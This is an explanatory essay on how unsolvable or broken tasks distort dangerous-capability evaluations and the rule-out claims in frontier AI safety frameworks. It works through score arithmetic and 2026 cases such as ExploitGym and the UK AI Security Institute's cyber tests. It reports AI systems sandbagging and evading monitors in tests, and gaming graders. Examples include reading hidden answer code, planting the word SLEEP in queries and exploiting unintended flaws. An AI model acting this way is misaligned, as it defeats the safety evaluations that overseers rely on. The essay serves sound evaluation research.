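# Proof That Test Tasks Can Be Solved in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks and Government Testing

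## How a low test score becomes evidence of safety

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping to make a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release, as do some government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Developers use the results to make decisions under a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a given level, called the capability threshold. A high score can show that a model has reached the threshold and oblige the developer to add safeguards. After a low score, the developer may make a rule-out claim, concluding that the model lacks the dangerous capability because it did badly on the tests, and decide that the added safeguards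 are unnecessary.

Models also fail tasks that nobody could complete, such as those that lack a file the solution needs or have a wrong answer key. These tasks lower a model's score no matter how capable it is.

### From one run to a release decision

ExploitGym is a public cyber test that OpenAI ran on its model GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Each task starts from a known vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can misuse), and the model has to turn it into a working exploit, meaning code that takes control of the flawed program. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, sets out the parts:

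- The instructions include a description of the vulnerability.
- The environment holds the source code, a compiled copy of the target and an input that triggers the bug. The exploit has to work against a separate, restricted remote target.
- The tools are whatever the environment already contains. The version that OpenAI used stays offline and blocks the installation of further packages.
- The budget is a cap on tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes. There is no limit on hours.
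- The grader, which decides whether an attempt succeeded, has two stages. The model must retrieve a "flag", a string that the target generates afresh, by running code on the target. A second AI model then judges whether the exploit used the intended vulnerability.

A model that completes most of a task, for instance by gaining the ability to read and write the program's memory, receives no credit. A fault in any part of the task can also make it impossible to solve. If the exploit needs a missing package, or the remote target differs from the practice copy in a way that matters, no model can get the flag, however skilled it is.

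Each run yields a pass or a fail, and evaluators use different methods to combine many runs into a score for the task suite. On SRE-Bench, where the model must work out what a compiled program does without its source code, OpenAI counts a challenge as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. By that measure, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 68.7%. ExploitBench gives partial credit for up to 16 intermediate achievements on each of 41 vulnerabilities. The score on Sandbox Bench, an internal suite of 22 challenges, is simply the percentage solved. Astra solved ten (45.5%) and Sol solved one (4.5%).

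The score is then compared with a threshold. For biology, OpenAI uses numerical thresholds that it calls indicative. One test has 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, and its threshold is 54%, the 80th-percentile score among the 19 scientists with PhDs who took it. Astra scored 41.36%. Such results help OpenAI decide whether a model reaches either of two levels, High and Critical. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

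The placement has major consequences. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks to strengthen protections, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). In biology, OpenAI ran four tests for the Critical level. Astra did not exceed the threshold on any of them, so OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical in that area.

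### The premises

Safety engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation write "safety cases", structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for an AI model based on an "inability argument", which is that the model poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. This argument depends on a rule-out claim, which needs at least five premises.

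- The tasks represent the danger.
- The evaluators elicited the model well, that is, they found the prompts, tools and budget that bring out its full ability.
- The model did not hold back.
- The tasks were solvable.
- The graders worked.

It is hard to choose tasks that represent the danger, and biology is one example. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites two findings. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage work. A test of protocol writing and a test of laboratory work would therefore support opposite conclusions about what a model adds.

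Better elicitation can raise a model's score from near the bottom of the scale to the top. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better surrounding software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

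The possibility of "sandbagging", in which a model underperforms on purpose, has become harder to dismiss. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without being detected. Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A model can suspect a test without sandbagging, but it must be able to recognise a test to sandbag on it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz suspects sandbagging in OpenAI's November models. OpenAI's own biology tests found slight regressions on one level and small gains on the other, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz's best explanation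 is that the model sensed the evaluation and made less effort. This is his inference, and differences between the tests might explain the gap just as well.

### An inability argument written out in full

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK institute set out an inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They start with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it into smaller claims until test results can support each one.

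In the worked example, the risk is that a model could help a technically minded amateur find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. Two suites of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string hidden in a target system, serve as a proxy for that ability. The argument is that if the model cannot raise the amateur's score to an apprentice's, it does not pose this risk.

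Goemans and colleagues set conditions for treating a low score as evidence of safety. The tasks must be strong indicators of real-world ability, and the score threshold must correspond to what real people of each skill level can do. The evaluators must have adequately elicited the model's abilities, and the model must not have sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, which they could still call hypothetical in 2024. They never state that the tasks must be solvable.

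The paper's definition of adequate tasks comes close to requiring that they be solvable. It says tasks are adequate if failure to score above the line *implies* that the risk is of no concern. Taken strictly, this excludes impossible tasks, because capable and incapable models both fail them. But the paper then divides adequacy into the choice of tasks and the placing of the score line, and leaves it as "an assumption unsupported by evidence" that these two cover everything. Neither covers whether a task can be solved. For example, a challenge can closely resemble a real attack but be impossible because its server never starts.

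Other parts of the template might catch a broken task by accident. Goemans and colleagues suggest independent review of the results to rule out material errors in how the evaluators ran the test, and they want elicitation to continue until no "spurious failures" remain. They also prefer to set the score threshold by having people attempt the tasks, and an apprentice who solves a task shows that it is solvable. But they accept expert estimates of how an apprentice would do as well, and an expert will naturally assume that the task works. They offer the template only as a proof of concept, so the omission is understandable, but a developer could follow every step without checking whether anyone can solve the tasks.

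### Four ways to score zero

A task is solvable if a person or model can complete it by the intended route with the tools, information and budget that the test provides, and if the grader accepts the correct result. Solvability therefore depends on the test conditions as much as on the problem. A puzzle that an expert can solve in an afternoon with internet access may be impossible offline.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) define a related notion, task validity, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. It requires that a task be solvable if and only if the agent has the ability being tested, which rules out impossible tasks and tasks with shortcuts. They distinguish this from outcome validity, which holds when the grader's verdict matches what the agent achieved.

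A model can score zero on a task because the task is impossible. OpenAI stopped relying on OPQA, an older test of AI research skill, partly because a review found problems in it that were "not solvable under test conditions". Zhu and colleagues mention that in WebArena, a test built on simulated websites, limits on the rate of requests prevented agents from finishing.

A model may also fail a task because it is very hard, and that failure looks the same as failure on an impossible task. The security lab Irregular gave Astra and Sol 226 challenges in software and hardware hacking, and neither model solved any of the seven in the "Elite" class. Those seven may be too hard for these models or impossible for anyone, and we can't tell which from these two results. Another model's success can sometimes settle the question. On Sandbox Bench, 21 of the 22 challenges might have been impossible judging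 by Sol's attempts alone, but Astra then solved at least nine of those 21.

Sometimes a model solves a task but the grader marks it as a failure. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which unstated assumptions about answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3%. OpenAI found that the public grader of SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding vulnerabilities in browser code, could not reliably trace a crash to its cause. The company says this produced an "error ceiling", and it added a second AI agent to audit the attempts.

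Finally, even when the task and the grader are both sound, a model may score low because the evaluators elicited it poorly or because it refused to answer. On a 60-question biology test with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63.33%, having refused many questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as successes, the score rose to 90.00%, above the threshold.

These causes need different fixes, but a suite score combines them. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking the outliers, because if agents consistently fail tasks that ought to be easy, the tasks may be impossible.

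### Why a success needs less support

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point out that a completed task conclusively establishes an ability, whereas a failed one does not establish its absence. When a model captures a flag by the intended route, its success shows that the task was solvable, that the grader could accept a correct answer and that the elicitation was good enough for that task. It does not show whether the task resembles a real attack. After a failure, solvability, grading and elicitation are all open questions.

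This holds only for legitimate successes. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, because some tasks were impossible by design and the grader counted an empty response as a correct refusal. In one ExploitBench task, Astra could not exploit the vulnerability it was given and instead took control through a different one it recalled from memory. This showed a dangerous skill, but not the one the task was meant to measure. The second stage of ExploitGym's grader is designed to catch such cases.

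Barnett and Thiergart conclude that current testing can never set an upper bound on what a model can do. They allow an exception in principle for misuse by people, because evaluators then need only be better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. Their argument rests mostly on elicitation, where somebody may always find a better prompt. Solvability is easier to establish, because one accepted solution, run under the test's own conditions, proves that the task can be solved as long as nobody changes the environment.

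### Where low scores still count in late 2026

In cybersecurity, rule-out claims have become much harder to support because the test suites are saturated, meaning that models score at or near the maximum. Goemans and colleagues suggested drawing challenges from Cybench, a public suite. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, each at the first attempt, according to *Section 3: Cyber*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also saturated the UK institute's cyber suite, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. OpenAI has retired two of its older cyber tests for the same reason, and Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench at the lowest effort setting. Saturation also makes models harder to compare. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber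 capabilities overhyped* attributes some of the confusion about Mythos Preview to benchmarks where scores were so close to the maximum that they hid its large lead over GPT-5.5 in developing exploits.

Developers have also become more willing to add safeguards without proof of danger. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, while saying in the *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the product met the definition of High. A developer that does this is no longer claiming to have ruled out that level of capability, so a few impossible tasks in the test suite do little harm.

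Low scores now matter mainly for the next capability level up and for smaller models. Anthropic says in its system card that it gave Claude Sonnet 5 lighter cyber safeguards than Mythos 5 because Sonnet 5 is much less capable at cyber tasks. In July, OpenAI placed every model in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) below High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, and it placed Astra below High in September. GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in November, while GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below it. One of the September results was 78.05% on a set of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI researchers had already found and fixed those bugs, which is at least some reason to think that the unsolved ones had a solution.

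Solvability is harder to show for the Critical level in biology. In one of OpenAI's four tests, the model predicts how mutations change the function of a human protein. The threshold is an R² of 0.60, where 1 is perfect prediction, and Astra reached 0.40. No single answer counts as solving this task, so showing that it can be solved means showing that someone could reach 0.60 from the data provided. Laboratory measurements contain noise that no solver can predict, which limits the achievable score. OpenAI says the threshold was difficult to choose and based it on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The experts' opinions may be a sensible guide to where danger begins, but they don't show that 0.60 is achievable. OpenAI also describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do, so Astra's true ability could be above the threshold even though its score was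 below it.

Anthropic faced a similar decision with Mythos 5.2 and did not trigger its second biology threshold, CB-2. Part of the evidence came from expert teams who used the model on demanding scenarios and wrote reports for graders to rate. No report to date has scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, according to the passage of Anthropic's card that Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it.

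## How unsolvable tasks distort a score

Let *u* be the share of tasks in a suite that nobody could solve, and let *p* be the share of the remaining tasks that the model solves. The model fails every unsolvable task, so its observed score is:

observed score = (1 − *u*) × *p*

A perfect solver has *p* = 1 and still scores only 1 − *u*. This is the suite's score ceiling.

Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 50%, and its model solves 70% of the solvable tasks. If every task is solvable, the model scores 70% and passes the threshold. If 35% of the tasks are unsolvable, the highest possible score is 65% and the model scores 0.65 × 0.70 = 45.5%, so the developer concludes that the model is below the threshold. To reach 50%, a model would have to solve about 77% of the solvable tasks. If more than half of the tasks were unsolvable, no model could reach the threshold.

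The loss is *u* × *p*, so strong models lose more points than weak ones. The model in the example loses 24.5 points because of the 35% of tasks that are unsolvable. On the same test, a model that solves 10% of the solvable tasks loses 3.5 points.

OSWorld tests how well AI agents operate a computer. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section no longer worked because websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions since the test came out. Many of the graders looked for page elements that no longer existed. An agent could therefore score at most about 72% on that section. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the broken tasks lowered one leading agent's score by 28 percentage points. That is the largest drop that 13 broken tasks out of 46 can cause, and it occurs only if the agent would otherwise have solved all 13.

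Unsolvable tasks do much less harm when evaluators only want to rank models, because they multiply every model's score by the same factor and leave the order unchanged. They also do little harm if the threshold comes from the scores of people who took the same test under the same conditions. Experts who can solve half of the solvable tasks would score 32.5% on the defective suite, still below the model's 45.5%. OpenAI set its 54% threshold for laboratory protocols from scientists' scores, so a wrong answer key would have lowered their scores along with Astra's. Its threshold for predicting the effects of mutations is based on expert opinion, so a wrong answer key would lower the model's score without lowering the threshold.

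### A score of zero

An evaluator who knows *u* can divide the observed score by 1 − *u* to recover *p*. This correction leaves a score of zero unchanged, but the unsolvable tasks still affect how much the evaluator can infer from it.

If a model succeeds on a given kind of task at a rate *r*, the probability that it fails *n* of them in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, provided the tasks are independent. The 95% upper bound on *r* is the value at which this probability drops to 5%. For 12 failures on 12 valid tasks, the bound is about 22%. If only four of the 12 tasks were solvable, the other eight failures were certain in advance and carry no information about the model. The bound for four failures is about 53%, so the model might succeed on more than half of such tasks.

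This bound describes how the model would do on further tasks of the same kind. In *New Report* (2026), a summary of its work on the statistics of AI tests, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a test's fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. A rule-out claim needs generalized accuracy, since attackers don't confine themselves to the test's tasks.

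The seven "Elite" hacking challenges that Astra failed are a real example. If each counts as one trial, seven failures put the upper bound on its success rate at about 35%. If only three of the seven were solvable, the bound would be 63%. Small sets of hard tasks can't support a tight bound even when every task is solvable. Bringing the bound below 10% takes 29 failures on solvable tasks, which would require a suite of 87 tasks if only a third were solvable.

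### How much one failure tells the evaluator

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a single failure suggests that a model lacks a capability. It is the probability of the failure if the model lacks the capability divided by the probability if the model has it. Suppose a capable model solves 80% of solvable tasks and an incapable model solves 10%. If every task is solvable, the capable model fails 20% of the time and the incapable model fails 90% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for one failure is 4.5.

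If the evaluator does not know which tasks are unsolvable, the probability of failure becomes *u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*). When *u* is 0.5, the capable model fails 60% of the time and the other model 95%, so the ratio drops to about 1.6 to 1. After one failure, an evaluator who started with even odds would be 82% confident of "not capable" if every task in the suite were solvable, but only 61% confident if half were unsolvable.

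| Share of unsolvable tasks | Score ceiling | One failure favours "not capable" by | Failures in a row needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4.5 to 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 90% | 3.3 to 1 | 3 |
| 20% | 80% | 2.6 to 1 | 4 |
| 35% | 65% | 1.9 to 1 | 5 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.6 to 1 | 7 |

Successes keep their value as evidence even when some tasks are unsolvable. The probability of a success is (1 − *u*) × *p* for both models, so 1 − *u* cancels out of the ratio, and a legitimate success favours "capable" by 8 to 1 on every row of the table. This is the arithmetic behind Barnett and Thiergart's contrast between completed and failed tasks.

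### Tasks that share a fault

The last column of the table assumes that each task is sound or unsolvable independently of the others. But tasks in a suite often share a server image, a grader or a template, so one fault in a shared part can make every task that uses it unsolvable.

Suppose 12 tasks run on the same server image, which has a 50% chance of being faulty. A capable model then has about a 50% chance of failing all 12, almost entirely because the image may be faulty, while a model that is not capable has about a 64% chance. The 12 failures therefore favour "not capable" by only 1.3 to 1. If each task had its own independent 50% chance of being unsolvable, the same failures would favour it by about 250 to 1.

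The 12 failures are even weaker evidence here than one failure would be. A model with a 10% success rate would usually solve at least one of 12 working tasks, so failing all 12 suggests that the faulty image is the cause.

A small chance of a shared fault matters too. If every task certainly worked, 12 failures would favour "not capable" by tens of millions to one. A 5% chance that one fault affects them all cuts this to about 6 to 1. If the chance of a shared fault is *c*, no number of failures can push the ratio above 1/*c*. One legitimate success on any of the tasks removes this problem, because it shows that the shared parts work.

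Repeated attempts at a task are all subject to the same faults in it. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, a suite of tasks that agents carry out through the command line. In one task, pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 ordinary attempts ended in infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantive work. A score sheet would show 18 failures, even though none of those attempts measured the agents' ability.

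Faults can also spread from one suite to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) found that errors in older tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reappear in newer tests built from them. Sometimes a single error recurs across many generated variants of a question. An evaluator who uses two suites as independent checks on each other may therefore count the same mistake twice.

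### Why defects gather among the hardest tasks

A sound task drops out of the unsolved set as soon as some model solves it, whereas an unsolvable task stays there. As models improve, a growing share of the tasks that they still fail is therefore unsolvable. For a single model, that share is:

*u* / (*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*))

If 5% of the tasks in a suite are unsolvable, a model that solves 20% of the rest will have only about 6% of its failures on unsolvable tasks. That share rises to 34% for a model that solves 90% of the rest, and to 84% for one that solves 99%.

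In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image classifiers. Human annotators had relabelled its 50,000 validation images and judged 11.1% of the original labels to be wrong. Guo ran 66 classifiers and kept the 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Among those with a clear annotation, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of image that someone collecting hard examples wants.

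Guo's formula for this is θ = π*c*/*f*. Here θ is the share of wrong labels among the images that every classifier fails, π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, *c* is the share of wrongly labelled images that every classifier fails, and *f* is the share of all images that every classifier fails. In the ImageNet case, *f* is 3.8%, which implies that *c* is about a fifth, compared with under 2% for correctly labelled images. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of remaining images, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4.

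The share of defects varies a good deal between suites. In *MMGist* (2026), 12 models that handle both images and text attempted 23,250 items. All 12 failed the same 695, and manual checks confirmed defects in only 27.8% of those. Careful selection may prevent defects from building up at all. For ImageNet-A, people picked clear images of single objects from photographs that an earlier classifier had misclassified. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole.

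None of these error rates can be applied directly to dangerous-capability tests, but unsolvable tasks distort the score in the same way in any suite where models have solved most of the sound tasks. This matters for rule-out claims because they now mostly concern the next capability level up, and the hardest tasks are the ones that separate a model from that level. Suppose a suite of 100 tasks has eight unsolvable ones, all among the 20 hardest. The overall defect rate is a tolerable 8%, but the rate among the hardest tasks is 40%. If the developer sets the threshold at half of those 20, a model has to solve ten of the 12 solvable tasks to reach it.

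Some cyber tests are especially prone to this problem because not every task in them has a known solution. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) acknowledges that some failures may come from vulnerabilities that nobody can exploit.

### Deleting the never-solved tasks

An evaluator might delete every task that no tested model or person has completed. This removes the unsolvable tasks, but it also removes solvable ones that are beyond current models.

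Results from Lue Chee Lip and colleagues suggest how many sound tasks might be lost if every unsolved task were dropped. Of the 125 Terminal-Bench tasks that no agent had passed honestly, they classed 78 as "certified-unsolved candidates". Each of these had a reference solution (a known solution to the task) that ran in the task's own environment and was accepted by the grader. Another 14 had a reference solution that failed, eight had attempts dominated by infrastructure failures, and four could be passed only by getting round the grader. The evidence did not settle whether the remaining 21 could be solved.

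Suppose a suite has 200 tasks, 40 of which have never been solved, and 25 of those 40 are sound (about the same proportion as the 78 out of 125). A model solves 90 tasks, or 45%. Deleting only the 15 doubtful tasks raises its score to 48.6%. Deleting all 40 raises it to 56.3%, which puts the model over a 50% threshold that it would miss if the 25 sound tasks were kept.

This error is at least on the cautious side for a safety decision, since it makes the model look more capable than it is. But the deletion also removes the tasks that would best register a jump in ability, leaving only those that some model or person has already solved. Agents failed a Terminal-Bench task called iron-codex in all 33 trials, typically using about 275,000 tokens per attempt, although its reference solution works. If a later model solved it, that would be informative, but an evaluator who had deleted the task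 would never find out.

Dividing the score by 1 − *u* gives the model's success rate on the solvable tasks, but it predicts the score on a repaired suite only if the repaired tasks are about as hard as the others. If defects are more common among hard tasks, many of the repaired tasks will still be hard. Guo found that 32% of the ImageNet images in a benchmark called ImageNet-Hard had no correct label among the accepted answers. Scoring models against the relabelled classes instead changed the best model's accuracy by only 1.0 point. Relabelling can remove credit for some answers and add it for others, so this is not a clean test of whether repaired tasks are as hard as the others, but it shows that a high defect rate does not always make a benchmark understate a model's ability by much.

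### Successes that should not count

Some defects raise scores. If *e* is the share of all tasks on which the grader accepts an attempt that did not solve the task as intended, the observed score becomes (1 − *u*) × *p* + *e*. In the earlier example, an *e* of 5% would raise the model's score from 45.5% to 50.5%, and the developer would reach the right decision by accident.

Zhu and colleagues found such a defect in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications. One kind of attack extracts information from a database by making it pause and timing the response. The grader checked only whether the pause command, SLEEP, appeared in the database's log, so agents could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. This inflated their performance by 32.5%.

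A success by an unintended route may still be worrying. On ExploitGym, Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but the judges accepted only 157 of the exploits as using the intended vulnerability. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 210 and 120. In the other cases the models had still gained unauthorised control of the target, usually through a different flaw found nearby. The lower figures are more relevant to whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, and the higher ones to whether it can break into the machine.

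The choice of how to count such runs can outweigh everything else in a result, as it did when the nonprofit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which the model succeeds half of the time. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

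- Counting the cheating attempts as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, which is well beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable.

When a model cheats on a task, the run doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure may therefore understate the model's ability, just as counting a failure on an unsolvable task may. Discarding such runs assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest, but it may well cheat most on the tasks it can't do. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

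METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but based this on evidence from outside its own suite: other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

The human measurements have a similar weakness. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR bases the length of a task only on successful human attempts. Including the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%, though it hardly changes how fast they grow. For some tasks, no one succeeded, so METR used an estimated time.

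Such estimates may become more important as the tasks get longer. METR published newer measurements in November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues set out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Those lengths are estimates too, and an estimate of how long a task would take a person is not evidence that a person could finish it.

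## Unsolvable tasks in cyber tests in 2026

Two sets of cyber tests used in 2026 contained tasks that nobody had shown to be solvable. One was ExploitGym, a public suite of 898 tasks, which OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Astra. The other belonged to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which disclosed in July that one of its cyber tasks had been impossible, and in August that some of its prompts had wrongly implied that a task had no permitted solution.

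### How ExploitGym got its tasks

Academic researchers designed ExploitGym. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design, gave access to their models and helped run some of the experiments.

In an ordinary capture-the-flag challenge, whoever hides the flag knows at least one way to reach it. ExploitGym's tasks start from bugs in real software, and for most of them nobody knows a solution at the start. Real bugs do make the tasks more realistic, and the newsletter *Agentic AI* praises the suite for not using toy puzzles "authored to be solvable".

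The largest group, 520 tasks, concerns ordinary programs such as the video software FFmpeg. Most of the bugs in these tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs unusual inputs to trigger failures. Another 185 tasks concern V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, and 193 concern the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

Every task comes with an input that triggers the bug, and Wang and colleagues checked that it works. For V8, they collected 403 candidate bugs and kept 185 that passed. Some bugs in ordinary programs had no such input, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write one and inspected the results by hand. They also rebuilt these programs without the debugging tools that halt a program at its first memory error, because those tools would have blocked every exploit.

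The researchers took several other precautions against tasks that are too easy. For example, they left out programs that already let a user run system commands. To rule out impossible tasks, they would have needed a working exploit for each bug, but only the kernel tasks from kernelCTF, a Google programme that collects kernel exploits, come with one.

### Why a real bug may not be enough

An ExploitGym task requires an attacker to run code on the target, which many bugs don't allow. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a July 2026 blog post, points out that some bugs can only crash a program. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an agent that decided its task was impossible because the program threw away the output that the bug corrupted, and no other code ever read it.

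Wang and colleagues do not have a known exploit for every task, because exploits are extremely difficult to write, and they acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible. They also see an advantage in not having every exploit, since models cannot have memorised solutions that nobody has published.

It is hard to tell a bug that cannot be exploited from one that is difficult to exploit. GPT-5.4 built a complete exploit from a V8 bug that looked unexploitable at first because the supplied input crashed only a debugging version of the engine and caused a harmless error in the normal version. An expert who glanced at that bug might well have classed the task as impossible.

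Models also misjudge bugs. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that the bug was not exploitable. Opus 4.7 averaged 14 minutes per task and solved seven, while the older Opus 4.6 averaged 67 minutes and solved 15. Opus 4.7 was probably right about some of the tasks it abandoned, but ExploitGym gives no credit for recognising that a task is impossible.

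### How many tasks are solvable

In the paper's main experiment, each agent had one attempt at each task, with a two-hour limit. Claude Mythos Preview did best, with 157 successes. Across all the experiments, including some longer runs, agents solved 239 tasks and left 659 unsolved.

*Brief notes* then reported that the ExploitGym researchers had estimated by email that 60–70% of the tasks are solvable in the standard configuration. That configuration switches off common defences, such as placing a program's data at random locations in memory. With the defences on, the solvable share is probably lower. When Wang and colleagues enabled defences and reran the 157 tasks on which Mythos Preview had succeeded, the model succeeded on only 45.

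In August, OpenAI reported that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in its own evaluations, across many attempts.

| What was counted | Tasks | Share of 898 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by Mythos Preview in two hours | 157 | 17% |
| Solved in any of the paper's experiments | 239 | 27% |
| Solvable, by the researchers' estimate | 539–629 | 60–70% |
| Solved at least once in OpenAI's evaluations | 700 | 78% |

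The last two rows conflict because, if only 629 tasks are solvable, at least 71 of the 700 successes were on tasks that should have been impossible. At the lower end of the estimate, at least 161 were.

The estimate may be too low. When the researchers made it, most of the tasks had no published solution, and the V8 example shows that a bug can look less useful than it is. OpenAI's stronger models may have found exploits the researchers did not expect to exist. At least 461 of the 659 tasks unsolved in the paper have since received a correct answer, so failure by every model tested in May was weak evidence that a task was impossible.

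OpenAI also used more generous settings. It counted a task as solved if any of many attempts succeeded, and METR says that some agents had budgets large enough to run for many days. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reports that extending the limit from two hours to six raised Mythos Preview's successes from 127 to 204. (The paper's main two-hour figure is 157, so the two sources probably draw on different runs.) But a longer run can't make a useless bug exploitable. OpenAI's settings explain the conflict only if the researchers' estimate assumed a tight time limit. If OpenAI ran the tasks with defences switched on, which *Brief notes* describes as possible, the conflict is larger.

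The third possibility is that some of the 700 successes did not use the intended bug. According to METR, OpenAI's configuration in July checked only whether the agent submitted the right flag. It did not check whether the exploit used the given vulnerability, a second check that OpenAI describes in its later system card for Astra. In the paper's experiments, GPT-5.5 alone captured 90 flags by unintended routes. That is more than the 71 successes left to explain at the upper end of the estimate, although some of those 90 tasks may also have had an intended solution.

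METR adds that agents had worked out correct flags without exploiting their targets, and that OpenAI's grader would have accepted those flags. This probably did not inflate the count much. The agents wrongly expected a second check to catch them, and 198 tasks still have no correct answer.

Unintended successes look like the simplest explanation, but the published figures can't confirm it or rule it out. Someone would have to record how the models solved each of the 700 solved tasks. Until then, 78% is not a firm lower limit on the share of solvable tasks. Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may be solvable.

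The uncertainty greatly affects what a score means. If the researchers' estimate is right, the highest possible score is 60–70%, and Mythos Preview, which scored 17% in the paper, solved 25–29% of the solvable tasks.

Sources also differ on the size of the suite. *Brief notes* gives 869 tasks, while Wang and colleagues and OpenAI give 898. *Agentic AI* explains that the full collection has 898 tasks and that version 1.0 of the public release contains 869 of them. The choice of total matters little here because 60–70% of 869 is 521–608 tasks, and OpenAI's 700 exceeds that range too.

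### Misconfigured tasks at the UK institute

In July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described a cyber evaluation that was impossible to solve because staff had accidentally misconfigured it. The model kept looking for a way to succeed, and its efforts set off a security alert. AISI says no damage resulted.

AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations to make sure cheating has not inflated the scores. Reviewers who look only for false successes could miss an impossible task, so they would also have to check whether each failed task could have been solved.

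The second case involved a cyber range, a simulated network that an agent must attack in many steps. AISI was comparing a new range with an existing one, using 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* explained in August that the prompt in some of these runs was wrong and led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope, although one did.

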